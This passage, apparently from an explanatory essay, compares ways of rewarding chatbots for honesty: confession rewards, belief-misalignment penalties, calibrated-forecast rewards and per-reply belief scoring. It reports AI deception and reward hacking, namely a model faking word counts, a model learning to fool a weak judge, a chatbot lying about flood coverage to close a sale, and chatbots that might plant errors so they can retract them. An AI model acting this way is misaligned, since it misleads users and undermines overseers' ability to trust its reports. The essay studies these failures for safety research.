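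A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, based on how complete and accurate it is. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats and admits it therefore gets the same reward for its answer as one that cheats and hides it, and a higher reward for its confession. Willison (2026), a blogger who covers AI, quotes a later post in which the OpenAI researchers compare this to an anonymous tip line, where the model can "collect the reward for turning itself in while still keeping the original reward".

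If the confession's judge rewards accuracy, an accurate report that nothing went wrong should earn as much as an accurate admission, so the model gains no new reason to misbehave and then confess. The confession also doesn't remove any reason the model already had to cheat, since the answer keeps whatever reward the cheating earned.

The same idea could help with retractions in conversation. Suppose the scorer asks the chatbot after each conversation whether it has anything to withdraw, and gives a reward *r* for any answer it doesn't find to be false. An honest chatbot gets *r*, and one that plants an error and retracts it gets *r* − *c*, so planting an error to retract it never raises its score, however large *r* is. A chatbot that hides an error gets *r* only if the scorer misses it. With *c* = 1 and *q* = 0.3, admitting the error is better when *r* is above about 2.3. The developer can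 safely set *r* well above that, rather than having to keep it within a narrow range.

OpenAI reports that, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it 4.4% of the time. This is a share of all answers, so the share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if the model broke instructions in half of its answers, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

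In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a number after each sentence as if it had counted the words, though some of the numbers were wrong. In its confession, it admitted that it hadn't met the requirement.

Another experiment used a weak judge, which the model could fool, to score both answers and confessions. During training, the model learned to fool the judge with its answers, and their true quality fell. But its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that will get past a judge. The experiments were small, and OpenAI presents them as a proof of concept.

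Most of the missed confessions came from confusion, such as when the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. If the flood chatbot believed reply 1, it would probably report in its confession that the answer was accurate. Confessions are better suited to catching a chatbot that knew the policy excluded floods and said otherwise to make a sale.

Even then, the homeowner doesn't see the confession. If the chatbot admitted the lie to its overseer right after reply 1, she would still put the probability that she is covered at 0.9 and might still cancel her other policy. Per-turn, final-answer and impression scores would all stay the same because she would have read the same replies. OpenAI acknowledges the general limitation that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it".

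The company that runs the chatbot could pass the confession on to her, which would turn it into something like reply 4. But if she then rated the conversation poorly, and the company used ratings to reward answers, the confession would lower the model's reward, and the model might learn to confess less.

### Rewarding a seller for what the buyer believes

The most direct way to train a model to leave an accurate impression is to reward it based on what the listener believes afterward. Abdulhai and colleagues did this with Llama 3 8B in their house-showing task, using about 9,700 pairs of dialogues. They penalized the seller for belief misalignment, the change in how far the simulated buyer's beliefs were from the truth. The task reward measures how well the seller did its job, and both scores run from 0 to 1.

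| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, trained for task reward | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, trained against misalignment | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| PPO, trained against misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The best model reduced belief misalignment from 0.49 in the Instruct version to 0.11, while task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40. Abdulhai and colleagues describe this as no significant sacrifice in performance, but a drop that large would matter to most companies.

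It is less clear that honesty caused the drop. The model trained with KTO purely for task reward also scored only 0.40, so the training itself may have hurt performance, whatever the goal. Fine-tuning on filtered dialogues cut misalignment to 0.25 without losing any task reward, and a developer might reasonably prefer that trade-off.

Telling a model to be truthful did not reliably reduce misalignment. Gemma 2 27B scored 0.33 for misalignment with the instruction and 0.48 without it. Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 0.75 with the instruction, worse than the 0.67 the paper reports for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct without it.

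The measure falls when a seller stops misleading the buyer, but also when it volunteers more true facts, so some of the improvement may not be a reduction in deception. The paper also describes the house's five features as fixed, so the model may partly have learned to recite that there is a garage and a basement but no backyard. Because the researchers evaluated the trained models with the same kind of measure they used as the reward, the results can't show whether the seller learned to inform people or only to satisfy a simulated buyer.

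Training on this measure would also teach the flood chatbot bad habits. Only the first and last beliefs count, so an error that it fully corrects wouldn't lower its score. Because the score is divided by the number of replies, the chatbot could also raise it by stopping early after informing the reader, or by continuing to talk after misleading her.

### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, used a better-designed reward and tested it on people. They aimed to train a model to express its uncertainty so that readers would end up as confident as the facts warrant. If readers assign a 70% probability to each of many answers after reading the model's text, about 70% of those answers should be right.

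Llama 2 7B first learned to express doubt. It wrote many answers to the same request, and another model summarised them in one paragraph, with confidence levels based on how often each claim appeared. Llama then learned to write such summaries itself.

The reinforcement learning stage worked as follows:

1. The researchers took a trivia question with a known answer and turned it into a broader request for a paragraph on the subject.
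2. The model wrote the paragraph.
3. A simulated reader used the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to the original question.
4. The model earned the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer.

Logarithmic scoring heavily penalizes confident falsehoods. The reward is −0.1 if the flood homeowner gives the truth a probability of 0.9, −0.4 if she gives it 0.7 (as she does after the correction), and −3.0 if she gives it 0.05 (as she does after reply 3). Like squared error, logarithmic scoring gives the best average result when the reader's confidence matches the evidence.

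It also rewards informative answers. If one in ten policies covers floods, a chatbot that tells every homeowner there is a 10% chance they are covered is perfectly calibrated, but it scores −0.33 on average. A chatbot that reads each policy and leaves the homeowner 99% sure of the right answer scores −0.01.

Two penalties protected the simulated reader from manipulation. The first applied when the reader's probabilities didn't add up to one, so the model couldn't gain by getting the reader to rate every answer as likely. The second kept the model from drifting too far from its starting point, which limited its ability to find wording that worked only on that reader.

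Band and colleagues then asked people to read the paragraphs and make forecasts, ignoring anything they already knew. Their forecasts were better calibrated than those of people who read text from a model trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate or more so. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science questions and biographies, which the training hadn't covered. Calibration was similar to that of several GPT-4 baselines, although GPT-4 got far more facts right. A model can therefore learn to be honest about its uncertainty even if it gets relatively few facts right.

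These readers had an easier job than the homeowner does. Many of the paragraphs gave explicit percentages, and Band and colleagues leave open how well people and models agree on vaguer phrases such as "fairly sure". Each reader also saw a single paragraph, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a model makes a claim and later retracts it.

### Rewarding beliefs after every reply

A developer could apply the same reward throughout a conversation, for example by measuring the reader's belief after replies 1, 3 and 5 of the flood conversation and adding up the three rewards. An honest chatbot leaves her belief at 0.1 throughout, and one that never corrects itself leaves it at 0.95 from reply 3 onward.

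| Conversation | After reply 1 | After reply 3 | After reply 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True throughout | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| False, then corrected | −2.3 | −3.0 | −0.4 | −5.7 |
| False, never corrected | −2.3 | −3.0 | −3.0 | −8.3 |

Honesty scores highest, correction second and silence lowest, and the developer doesn't have to choose a value for *r*. Rewarding only the final belief would give the same order but a much weaker reason to avoid the error. The corrected lie would score only 0.25 less than honesty, so the chatbot would gain by telling it whenever the resulting sale added more than 0.25 to its reward. If the simulated reader completely forgot a claim once the chatbot withdrew it, the corrected lie would score the same as honesty.

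This reward depends on knowing the truth, so it works best for questions that the developer can check. It could also teach a chatbot to plant errors if corrections make readers trust it more. Suppose an early error lowers the reader's belief in the truth from 0.9 to 0.1 for one reply, and correcting it raises her confidence in each later true answer from 0.9 to 0.92. The error reduces the total reward by 2.2 and each later answer adds back about 0.02, so the chatbot recovers the loss after roughly 100 answers. That is a long conversation, but if the developer weights claims by importance, the chatbot could recover the loss from a trivial error much sooner.

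A developer can watch for this during training by tracking how often the chatbot's first answers are false. If that rate rises along with the number of retractions, the chatbot may be making mistakes in order to correct them. Comparing the chatbot with one trained without a reward for corrections, as Kumar and colleagues did when they removed their bonus, would help rule out other causes.
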